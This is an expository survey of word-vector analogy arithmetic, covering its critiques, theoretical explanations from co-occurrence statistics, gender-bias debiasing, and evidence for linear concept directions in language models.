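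Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) worked out why c wins in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Let d be the correct answer, and write $o_1=b-a$ for the offset in the example pair and $o_2=d-c$ for the offset in the pair to be completed. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

$$(c+o_1)\cdot d=c\cdot d+o_1\cdot o_2+o_1\cdot c.$$

The first term measures how similar c and d are, and the second measures how well the two offsets agree. The third doesn't depend on the answer. In the invented example, the terms are 8, 2 and −1, so queen's score comes mostly from its similarity to king and much less from the agreement between the offsets. Fournier and colleagues found the same imbalance in the word2vec vectors that Google trained on news articles.

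For vectors of length 1, the correct answer beats c only if

$$o_1\cdot o_2>1-c\cdot d.$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_2$. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore be greater than ½. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets for the same relation was about 0.30 for grammatical endings and lower for other types of relation, so c usually ranks above the correct answer.

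The problem with the invented example is instead the length of its offsets. They point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.89, but the step from man to woman is less than half as long as the step from king to queen. For real words, Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are long enough and that the problem is their direction. Some researchers had suggested that short offsets explained those results too.

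### Answering without the offset

Even with the question words excluded, the program might find the right answer just because that answer is close to c. Linzen tested this with baselines that leave out or reverse part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of c, ignoring a and b. Another ignores only a and returns the word nearest to b + c. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the right answer.

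In the invented example, the nearest neighbour of king is throne, with a cosine of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for queen. The offset is therefore doing some work there, even though it can't beat king. Linzen ran the same comparison on skip-gram vectors, using the 14 relations of Mikolov and colleagues. With five words of context on either side, the overall results were:

| Method | Parts of the question it uses | Accuracy |
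|---|---|---|
| Full arithmetic | a, b and c | 60% |
| Word nearest to b + c | b and c | 31% |
| Nearest neighbour of c | c | 24% |

The full arithmetic beat the baselines for every relation, but by very different margins. For plural nouns, the nearest neighbour of c was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. A high score for plurals therefore mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana", and is weak evidence of a common offset from singular to plural. For superlatives, the baselines did poorly, so successes such as "easy" to "easiest" are better evidence that the offset matters.

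The choice of context also affected the results. With only two words on either side, the full arithmetic scored 53%, lower than the 60% above, but the nearest-neighbour baseline scored only 11%. These vectors therefore gave the strongest evidence for consistent offsets, despite having the lowest overall score.

Linzen then reversed the questions. If "debug" to "debugging" is a consistent offset, going from "debugging" back to "debug" only reverses its sign, so accuracy should stay the same. Accuracy fell instead, by 11 percentage points on average. For common capitals it fell from 90% to 53%, even though each country has one capital. Across the relations, changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline. This suggests that accuracy depends partly on how many other words lie near the answer.

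Accuracy for cities and states fell furthest, from 69% to 17%. A state has many cities, and a single offset can't represent that exactly. If adding the same offset to Chicago and Springfield gives Illinois, then the two cities must have the same vector. The same problem arises for "mother", because siblings share a mother. Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices avoid this, since a matrix can turn two different vectors into the same one.

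### Forty relations instead of fourteen

The original test also happened to contain relations that suit the arithmetic. GloVe, another method for learning word vectors, reportedly answered 75% of analogy questions correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe's accuracy fell below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced that test set.

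BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, so no single relation dominates. They fall into four types:

- inflection, or grammatical endings, such as the plural
- derivation, which forms new words, as in "teach" and "teacher"
- encyclopedic knowledge, such as capitals and animal sounds
- lexical relations, such as synonyms and antonyms.

In tests by Fournier and colleagues, GloVe's accuracy was 65% on inflection questions, 17% on derivation, 28% on encyclopedic and 8% on lexical questions, with an average of about 29%.

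The low score for synonyms and antonyms is to be expected, because these relations hold in both directions. Adding the same offset o would have to turn "old" into "young" and "young" into "old", which is possible only if o is zero. A test can order every pair the same way, for example from larger to smaller, but then the offset represents a change in size rather than the relation "opposite of".

The drop from 75% to below 30% rules out the general claim that word vectors store relations as offsets, though GloVe's vectors may contain information about these relations in a form that addition can't recover. Lee and colleagues conclude more narrowly that any such claim has to specify the vectors, the test and the relations.

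### Measuring whether offsets are parallel

Critics had shown that the usual test is a poor measure of offsets, which left open whether the offsets are consistent. Fournier and colleagues looked for a way to check this without relying on nearness. They found that the obvious method, averaging the cosines between all the offsets for one relation, can also mislead.

Suppose that countries are in one part of the space and capitals in another, with France = (0, 1), China = (0, −1), Paris = (10, 1) and Beijing = (10, −1). The offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. If the words are paired wrongly, the offset from France to Beijing is (10, −2) and the offset from China to Paris is (10, 2), but their cosine is still 0.92. The cosine is high mainly because the two groups are far apart, and it would be high even if the vectors contained no information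 about which capital belongs to which country.

Fournier and colleagues therefore compared correct pairs with shuffled ones. For each relation, they

1. computed the offset of every correct pair and the cosine between every two offsets
2. kept the first words in place, shuffled the second words so that no pair was correct, and computed the cosines again
3. measured how often a cosine from the correct pairs was higher than one from the shuffled pairs
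4. repeated the comparison with 50 shuffles and averaged the results.

They call the average the pairing consistency score. It is 0.5 if correct pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and 1 if they are always more parallel. When Fournier and colleagues applied the measure to artificial relations made of mismatched words, it stayed at about 0.5, as it should. The Google News vectors had these results:

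| Type of relation | Accuracy on the usual test | Accuracy with question words allowed | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Derivation | 16% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Lexical | 6% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

For inflection, the offsets from singular to plural and from one verb form to another are far from identical, but they are clearly more parallel than when the pairs are shuffled. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling lowers the average cosine only from 0.20 to 0.17, so most of the parallelism comes from the distance between the groups of words. The vectors distinguish capitals from countries, for example, much better than they match each capital to its country.

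The encyclopedic row is also odd because allowing the question words as answers didn't lower accuracy. This is probably because some pairs share an answer. In "Argentina is to Spanish as Mexico is to ?", the correct answer is "Spanish", which the usual test excludes because it appears in the question.

The new score also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency for all four types, including 0.92 for inflection. On the usual test, it answered only 36% of the inflection questions correctly, about half as many as the Google News vectors. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, a 2021 paper, accepts the evidence that vectors encode real regularities beyond similarity and agrees that the usual test is not a useful measure of them.

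Pairing consistency measures how reliably the offsets of correct pairs are more parallel than those of wrong pairs, so a tiny but regular difference could produce a high score even if the correct pairs' offsets are far from parallel. A high score also doesn't show that any system uses the offsets. Researchers compute them after training, and word2vec never adds or subtracts them during training to answer a question.

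### What people mean by the same relation

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a model of how people reason by analogy. To test it on modern word vectors, Chen and colleagues showed people two pairs of words, such as "kitten : cat" and "chick : chicken", and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the two relations were. Their first experiment covered 6,200 comparisons across ten types of relation, with at least ten usable ratings for each comparison. They compared these ratings with the cosine between the two pairs' vector offsets.

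The cosine matched people best for relations such as "soldier : gun" and "farmer : tractor", where someone uses a tool. It failed for synonyms such as "car : auto", for contrasts such as "old : young", and for pairs such as "fire : cold", where the second word names something the first is not. Chen and colleagues suggest that synonym pairs are alike in having short offsets, whatever their direction. Measuring the distance between offsets instead of the angle improved the fit for contrasts and for pairs like "fire : cold". The fit was also very good for relations of place and time, such as "library : book", but it was still weak for several other types, and no single measure worked for all ten.

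Better vectors might close some of these gaps, but Chen and colleagues also looked for judgements that no fixed offset could reproduce, however good the vectors were. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's judgements changed with the order. They rated the similarity of the relations 4.76 on average when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 when they saw the pairs in the reverse order. In the first order, people may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted person doesn't want to run. In the reverse order, they may think that running makes people exhausted, a relation that doesn't hold between smiling and anger.

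Most of the 500 comparisons showed no clear effect of order, but 77 showed a statistically significant one, when chance alone would produce about 25.

The last experiment used sets of three pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". A nurse looks after a patient as a mother looks after a baby, and a baby grows up as a tadpole does, but a patient doesn't grow into a nurse. Across twelve such sets, people rated the first two analogies at about 5.4 on average and the third, between the first and last pairs, at 3.0.

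This is awkward for a model based on offsets, because two offsets that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. If both cosines are 0.9, for example, the third must be at least 0.62. The constraint is much weaker at the low cosines that real offsets have. If two cosines are 0.3, the third could be as low as −0.82. The geometry alone therefore doesn't prove that word vectors must fail here. The stronger evidence is that neither word2vec nor GloVe gave the third kind of comparison reliably lower similarity than the others.

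"Mother : baby" has only one offset, but people can use it to think about care or about growth, and the other pair in the analogy helps them choose. A program with labelled relations could store "looks after" and "grows into" as separate facts and match whichever fits, as the structure-mapping program does. Vectors could also account for this flexibility if people transform a concept's vector to suit the task, as Piantadosi and colleagues propose, but that requires a step to select the relevant relation, which simple subtraction lacks.

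### The gender-bias case

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues used offsets to study prejudice. They searched word2vec vectors trained on Google News for pairs of words whose offset was parallel to she − he. Some pairs were harmless, such as "sister" and "brother", but others were stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

As a remedy, they combined the offsets of several pairs, such as "she" and "he", into one gender direction, then subtracted the component along that direction from each word that ought to be neutral. Researchers later used the same subtraction in amnesic probing.

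In *Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor* (2020), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot object that a program can't give the unprejudiced answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" if it isn't allowed to answer "doctor". It has to name another word, and if that word is "nurse", the result looks like evidence of bias. Linzen's experiment suggests how often this matters, since the program ranked the excluded word c first in 93% of his questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' search for parallel pairs has a similar limitation. It could never return the pair "doctor" and "doctor", because their offset is zero, which isn't parallel to anything.

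The objection undermines the analogies as evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. A researcher can use a dot product to measure how far "nurse" leans towards "she" without relying on analogies.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors that had been corrected by removing the gender direction. Words that had leaned strongly towards "he" or "she" in the original vectors still fell into two groups that largely matched those leanings. A classifier trained on some of the corrected vectors could also predict the original leanings of other words.

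A small invented example makes this less surprising. Suppose the first number in each vector is its component along the gender direction, and nurse = (−0.4, 0.9, 0), receptionist = (−0.3, 0.9, 0.1) and engineer = (0.4, 0, 0.9). Setting the first number to zero removes that component, but nurse and receptionist still have a cosine of 0.99, while nurse and engineer have a cosine of 0. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean towards "she" can therefore guess that "nurse" did too.

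Many words differ in other ways as well as in their gender associations, so gender information is spread across more than one direction in the vector space. The she − he direction was a real regularity and useful for measuring bias. Removing it made the corrected words look neutral by that measure, but the bias still showed in which words were their neighbours.

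## Why word counts produce analogies

Word2vec is trained only on which words occur near each other, not on analogies, yet its vectors contain some fairly consistent offsets, especially for plurals and verb forms. Most explanations therefore start from counts of how often words occur together.

### What word2vec aims at

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what value each dot product would reach if training succeeded completely. Take one word $w$ and one neighbour $c$. Suppose the pair occurs $n$ times in the text, and we would expect $m$ times by chance. Training draws $k$ negatives for every real pair, so it also presents $w$ and $c$ as a false pair about $km$ times, provided that it draws the negatives in proportion to their plain frequency. If $x$ is the dot product $w\cdot c$, the part of the training objective that concerns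 this pair is

$$n\log\sigma(x)+km\log\sigma(-x).$$

At the maximum the slope is zero, which means that $n\,\sigma(-x)=km\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, it follows that

$$x=\log\frac{n}{km}=\log\frac{n}{m}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k.$$

In the earlier example, "coffee" and "drink" occurred together 60 times, against 2 expected by chance. With five negatives, training presents the pair as real 60 times and as false about 10 times. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 60/70, or 0.86, which requires a dot product of log 6, or about 1.8, equal to the PMI of 3.4 minus log 5.

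These values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Word2vec approximates this table by multiplying two much smaller ones, which contain the word vectors and the neighbour vectors. This is called factorising the table, and word2vec does it implicitly because it never builds the large table.

The calculation assumes that training can set each dot product independently, which would require vectors with very many dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so training had to set about 36 billion dot products. Even with 1,000 numbers per vector, the model had only one adjustable number for every 95 dot products. Two words that never occur together would also need a dot product of minus infinity. In their experiments, the trained models missed the best possible value of the objective by 6% to 39%.

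When the vectors can't fit the whole table, training fits frequent pairs better than rare ones, because frequent pairs count for more in the objective. A standard method that weights every cell equally did worse than word2vec on analogies, and Levy and Goldberg suspected the difference in weighting was the reason.

### From ratios to offsets

The developers of GloVe proposed in 2014 that a relation between words appears in the text as a ratio. For "king is to queen as man is to woman", the condition is

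$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{king})}{p(x\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(x\mid\text{man})}{p(x\mid\text{woman})}\quad\text{for every word }x,$$

where $p(x\mid\text{king})$ is the share of the words near "king" that are $x$. If "he" is eight times as common near "king" as near "queen", for example, it should also be about eight times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Crown" is much more common near "king" than near "man", but that doesn't matter as long as it is about equally common near "king" and "queen", and about equally rare near "man" and "woman".

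Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that this condition gives parallel offsets if word2vec reproduces its table exactly. The logarithm of the left-hand ratio is PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen), since the overall frequency of $x$ cancels. Each PMI is a dot product with the neighbour vector $c_x$, plus log $k$, which also cancels. With exact equality, the condition therefore becomes

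$$c_x\cdot(\text{king}-\text{queen})=c_x\cdot(\text{man}-\text{woman})\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The difference between the two offsets must have a dot product of zero with every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors together span the space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so the offsets are equal. The same argument in reverse shows that equal offsets give equal ratios.

This doesn't explain why real text should satisfy the condition even roughly, or why the result should still hold for vectors with too few dimensions to reproduce the table.

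### What the earlier explanations assume

In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a model of text production in which a vector for the current topic drifts over the surface of a sphere and determines which words are likely. Assuming also that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, they derived that the dot product of two word vectors is close to the words' PMI, and that deviations from the ratio condition stay small enough for analogies to work. However, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found that word2vec's vectors are generally not spread evenly.

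Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales (2019) based their explanation on paraphrase, defining two sets of words as paraphrases if they predict the same neighbouring words. The analogy holds if "king" and "woman" together predict much the same neighbours as "queen" and "man" do. An earlier version by Gittens and colleagues assumed that all words are equally common, which is far from true. Allen and Hospedales instead included explicit terms for the errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales gave no systematic evidence that real words fit the account, and the 2021 paper *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* also disputes it.

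Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid assumptions about how the vectors are spread, but they need others. For their main theorem, word2vec must fit its table exactly, each word in the analogy must be equally likely to occur again near itself, and the neighbour vectors must be a scaled copy of the word vectors. The distance between two word vectors then depends only on

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y),$$

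and gets smaller as this quantity increases. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, so the quantity must be the same for king and queen as for man and woman.

On Wikipedia, the correlation between this quantity and the vectors' closeness was only about 0.5. The theorem was better at predicting which relations are difficult. Across the 14 relations of the original test, accuracy was lower where the quantity varied more from pair to pair (correlation −0.70). Accuracy was 95% for common capitals, which typically occurred near their countries about 3,400 times, but 9% for currencies, which typically occurred near their countries only 19 times. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that counts for such rare pairs are unreliable and that word2vec also fits them less closely.

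### Words as lists of attributes

To explain where the ratios come from, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, drew on psychology experiments that describe words by lists of features. In their model, a word is a list of attributes with two possible values each, such as royal or not royal, and female or male. Each attribute raises or lowers the chance that two words occur together, and it does so independently of the other attributes:

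$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}F_k(i,j).$$

If both values of attribute $k$ are equally common, the factor $F_k$ is $1+s_k$ when words $i$ and $j$ have the same value and $1-s_k$ when their values differ. Here $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute.

The ratio condition follows. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so when we divide their probabilities of occurring near some word $x$, every factor except the one for gender cancels. Dividing the probabilities for "man" and "woman" leaves the same factor.

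Suppose there are only two attributes, royalty and gender, each with strength 0.5. A match then multiplies the chance of occurring together by 1.5 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.5. These are the values for each word in the context of "queen":

| Word | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio to chance | Logarithm (PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| king | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
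| woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

With the raw ratios, king − man is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but queen − woman is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. Being royal triples the ratio in both cases, and tripling a larger number adds more. With logarithms, both differences are log 3, or about 1.10, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. These differences are also equal in the contexts "king", "man" and "woman".

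These are still rows of a table with one column for every word. To see why short vectors have the same offsets, write $r$ for royalty and $g$ for gender, with royal and female as +1 and their opposites as −1. Every PMI value in the example is then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=-0.29+0.55\,(r_ir_j+g_ig_j).$$

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two short vectors. Giving each word the vector $0.74\,(r,g)$ reproduces it, since 0.74² is 0.55. Queen is then (0.74, 0.74), king is (0.74, −0.74), woman is (−0.74, 0.74) and man is (−0.74, −0.74). Both king − man and queen − woman are (1.48, 0). Each additional attribute adds a term to the sum and needs another dimension, but the offsets stay exactly parallel whatever the strengths.

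### How many dimensions to keep

Word vectors used in practice have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so it matters which parts they preserve. A symmetric table can be broken down into patterns called eigenvectors, each of which assigns a number to every word. The eigenvalue of a pattern measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for, so the best approximation with $K$ dimensions usually keeps the $K$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

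The table of raw ratios in the example has four patterns. One is the same for every word, one encodes royalty and one encodes gender, with eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 2. The fourth has an eigenvalue of 1 and encodes the product of the two attributes, so it groups queen with man and king with woman. The full vectors are

- queen = (1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.5)
- king = (1, 0.71, −0.71, −0.5)
- woman = (1, −0.71, 0.71, −0.5)
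- man = (1, −0.71, −0.71, 0.5).

If we keep only the first two numbers, king and queen have the same vector, so we can't tell them apart. With three, king − man + woman is exactly queen. Keeping all four reproduces the raw ratios perfectly but makes the analogy less accurate, because king − man + woman becomes (1, 0.71, 0.71, −1.5), which is 2 units from queen but only 1.73 from king.

The table of logarithms doesn't have this problem because it has no pattern for the product. Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference in Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Vectors based on logarithms always did better than vectors based on raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

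Korchinski and colleagues also use the eigenvalues to argue against Arora's model. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, as the model assumes, the main eigenvalues of the PMI table would all be the same size, but in real text they vary widely. The strongest patterns also have recognisable meanings, some related to the analogies, which would be surprising if no direction were special. These findings undermine Arora's derivation, though the ratio condition could still hold for another reason, such as independent attributes.

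### Noise and missing pairs

Real words don't come in every combination of attributes, and their counts are noisy, so Korchinski and colleagues tested how much disorder their model could tolerate. With 12 attributes, there are 4,096 possible words. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every PMI value produces noise eigenvalues of up to about 2√4,096, or 128. An attribute of strength 0.5 has a much larger eigenvalue, about 2,250, because it affects the whole table consistently while the noise mostly cancels out. Analogies remained accurate until the vectors had so many dimensions that they also included many of the noise patterns.

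They also deleted 85% of the words at random, which removed more than 97% of the table. Even with some noise added, the remaining words still gave excellent results.

In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported that analogies still worked after they removed from the training text every sentence containing both words of any pair in a relation, such as "king" and "queen". The attribute model explains this result. Each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so with 12 attributes the removal affects only 4,096 of nearly 17 million cells. When Korchinski and colleagues set these cells to zero in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little. The offset from "king" to "queen" therefore comes mainly from how often each word occurs near thousands of others, such as "he" and "her".

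This result is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which the offset depends on how often the two words of a pair occur together. Perhaps currency analogies fail because currency words are rare overall, which would leave little information about them in any context.

The tests on Wikipedia only count how often the right word is nearest to the target, and Linzen used baselines to show that this can happen without consistent offsets. Without noise, the attribute model also predicts exactly parallel offsets, which Fournier and colleagues didn't find in real vectors. The model therefore describes, at best, a tendency in real text.

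### The order in which word2vec learns

Levy and Goldberg's result describes a table that word2vec can't fully reproduce, so it doesn't settle which approximation training ends up with. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified version of word2vec. They replaced the objective with a polynomial that is accurate while the vectors are small, changed the weights on word pairs, and used one vector for each word instead of two. Training then fits the dot products to

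$$M_{ij}=\frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\big)}.$$

For "coffee" and "drink", with 60 occurrences against 2 expected, $M_{ij}$ is 58/31, or about 1.87. Every value lies between −2 and 2, so a pair that never occurs scores −2 instead of minus infinity, and two rare words that share one sentence can't score above 2. For weak associations, $M_{ij}$ is close to PMI. In the example with two attributes, against the context "queen", king − man is 0.91 and queen − woman is 1.05. The differences are no longer identical, but they are much closer than the 0.5 and 1.5 from the raw ratios.

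The simplified model learns the patterns in this table separately, in order of strength. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off after a time of about

$$\tau=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2},$$

where $s_0$ is its small initial size. If $s_0^2$ is 0.0001, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 takes 1.15 units of time and one with eigenvalue 5 takes 2.16. A short training run therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions, since both leave out the weaker patterns.

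Karkada and colleagues trained the models on two billion words of Wikipedia, with 200 numbers per vector. The three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words nearest to the first included "Jones" and "Scott", and those nearest to the second included "government" and "council". By about the hundredth pattern, the nearest words no longer had an obvious theme. The scores on the usual analogy test were:

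| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Strongest patterns of $M$, computed directly | 66.3% |
| Strongest patterns of PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Strongest patterns of PMI | 8.4% |

Plain PMI does badly because its extreme negative values for rare combinations take up most of the available dimensions. Good analogies therefore depend on both the logarithm and how training approximates the table.

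The offset between two verb forms, such as went − going, draws on several patterns, many of them related to history or change over time. None of the strongest patterns represents only "gender" or "past tense". Karkada and colleagues describe the offsets for one relation as a shared vector plus random noise. Adding dimensions at first captures more of the shared vector, but later adds mostly noise. Accuracy can stay high even then, because words also move further apart. Japan + Paris − France may land further from Tokyo than before, yet Tokyo may still be the nearest word.

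This would explain why real offsets are only loosely parallel. But the average offset stays exactly the same when the capitals are paired with the wrong countries, so finding a part that the offsets share can't replace Fournier and colleagues' comparison with shuffled pairs.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to simplified models that predict the next word. It also describes concepts as emerging from the main patterns in the training statistics.

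### Circles and maps

Months and places vary along a scale instead of having one of two values, so they don't fit the attribute model well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the explanation to such concepts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, March and May are about as strongly associated as October and December.

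Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose the association is 1 between a season and itself, 0 between neighbouring seasons and −1 between opposite ones. Then winter = (1, 0), spring = (0, 1), summer = (−1, 0) and autumn = (0, −1) reproduce the table exactly, and these points lie on a circle. For any number of evenly spaced items on a cycle, the patterns in the table are waves, and the slowest pair of waves forms a circle. Faster waves add ripples. If associations fall off exponentially with distance, the amplitude of the wave that repeats $n$ times a year is approximately proportional to

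$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the associations fall off and the whole year has length 2. Faster waves are therefore weaker.

Years don't repeat, so they form a rippled curve with two ends. Places vary in two dimensions, and a linear probe can recover their latitude and longitude from the vectors. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They also compared their predictions with the activations of language models, which contain similar circles. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. For example, "January" and "February" both occur near "snow", even if they never occur near each other.

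*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. In one example, the symmetries among major and minor chords lead to the circle of fifths, the order in which musicians traditionally arrange keys.

The circle also shows why analogy arithmetic can't work for every regular relation. The offset from spring to summer is (−1, −1). Adding it to autumn gives (−1, −2), which is far from winter at (1, 0). Moving to the next season is a quarter turn, so it has to be represented by a matrix, like the ones Paccanaro and Hinton used for their dial of numbers.

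### What the derivation means for the three views

Word2vec stores no rule about royalty or gender. If Korchinski and colleagues are right, regularities in text are enough to produce offsets that look as if the network had applied such a rule. This supports the connectionist view that people can describe a network with rules that it doesn't contain.

The attribute model starts with discrete attributes that combine freely, which is close to the classical view of concepts. A classical theorist could say that the text has this structure because the people who wrote it think in symbols, and that word2vec only picks up traces of their thinking. The vectors for months weaken this argument, since a similar derivation works for a continuous scale with no discrete attributes. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own distinction also weakens it. "Female" helps define "queen", just as "has a handle" helps define "cup",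 but neither is a part that a process could move into another role.

The model also fits the structured-vector view. In the example, a word's vector is its royalty value times a vector for royalty, plus its gender value times a vector for gender. This is a simple tensor product representation, with the attributes as roles and the values +1 and −1 as fillers. However, word2vec never reads out these values during training. The model describes only single words, so it doesn't show whether a network could keep track of who hit whom.

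### Word use and meaning

All these derivations start from how people use words. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. When the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to and can't help.

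Language models can now answer questions like this sensibly, so the story no longer works as a prediction about behaviour, but the argument about reference still applies to word counts. In the example with two attributes, swapping king with queen and man with woman would leave the table of counts unchanged, so nothing in the table determines which words are the female ones. The map has the same ambiguity, because rotating or mirroring it leaves every distance unchanged. A probe can recover latitude from the vectors only after a researcher supplies the latitudes of some cities. A larger vocabulary would break many of these symmetries, but only by adding more relations between words.

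Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a system doesn't need a body or a camera for its internal states to refer to things. They draw on theories in which a state can refer to a thing if it carries information about it and the system's history has shaped the system to use that information. Text carries information about the world because people write about the world. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they reward it partly for getting facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training can provide the kind of history these theories require.

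This reply works less well for word2vec. Its vectors carry information about where cities are, but they are trained only to predict neighbouring words. If every text placed a city in the wrong country, a vector that encoded the same error would still do well in training.

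## Whether language models store concepts as directions

In a language model, the activation for "bank" depends on the words before it, so researchers can't look up a single vector for the word as they can with word2vec. They have to choose a sentence, a token and a layer, and different choices can give different results. An activation also holds more than a word's meaning. The activation at "Poland", for example, may contain facts about the country, the word's spelling and a prediction of the next word.

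Context lets a network represent properties that no single word determines. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "Not too bad actually", a positive answer that contains a negative word. Fixed word vectors also can't represent a statement's truth, because it depends on the whole statement.

### Forms of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature can be any property or relation that researchers try to measure or change, such as gender, tense or the truth of a statement. The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers all the features a network uses, and a weak form, which covers only some. Exceptions can refute only the strong form, and a single exception is sufficient.

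Park and colleagues (2024) studied concepts that people can define with pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Lee and colleagues report that they separated three claims:

- The differences between the two words in each pair all lie in a shared subspace, such as a single line.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector to an activation changes the concept.

Probe results that support the second claim don't necessarily support the third. Park and colleagues proved that the three claims fit together if one measures angles between vectors in a suitable way. In Llama 2 7B, they found directions for gender, English-to-French translation and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

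The proof applies only to the last layer, just before the model turns its activation into probabilities for the next word. Experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Arithmetic inside the network

With word2vec, researchers add and subtract the vectors after training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer language model, does some of this arithmetic itself. They gave it one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The top word was "Poland" in the middle of the network and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19, because the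 feed-forward network at that layer added a particular vector to the activations.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the same vector works for other countries. They gave the model a meaningless repeating text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which it would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward networks with the vector from the Poland question, the model's top word became "Beijing". They found similar vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense:

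| Task | Right answer became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital letter | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In many other cases, the right answer rose in the ranking but didn't reach first place. The correct capital, for example, moved from about tenth place to third on average.

This is better evidence that a network uses offsets than analogy tests are, because the model adds the vector in its own computation and the vector still works in an unrelated text. Adding the same vector can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing" only if the activations for the two countries already differ in the right way, so the vector doesn't contain a list of capitals. The method worked only for relations in which each item has one partner, and the effects on capitals and past tenses were weaker in a larger model, GPT-J.

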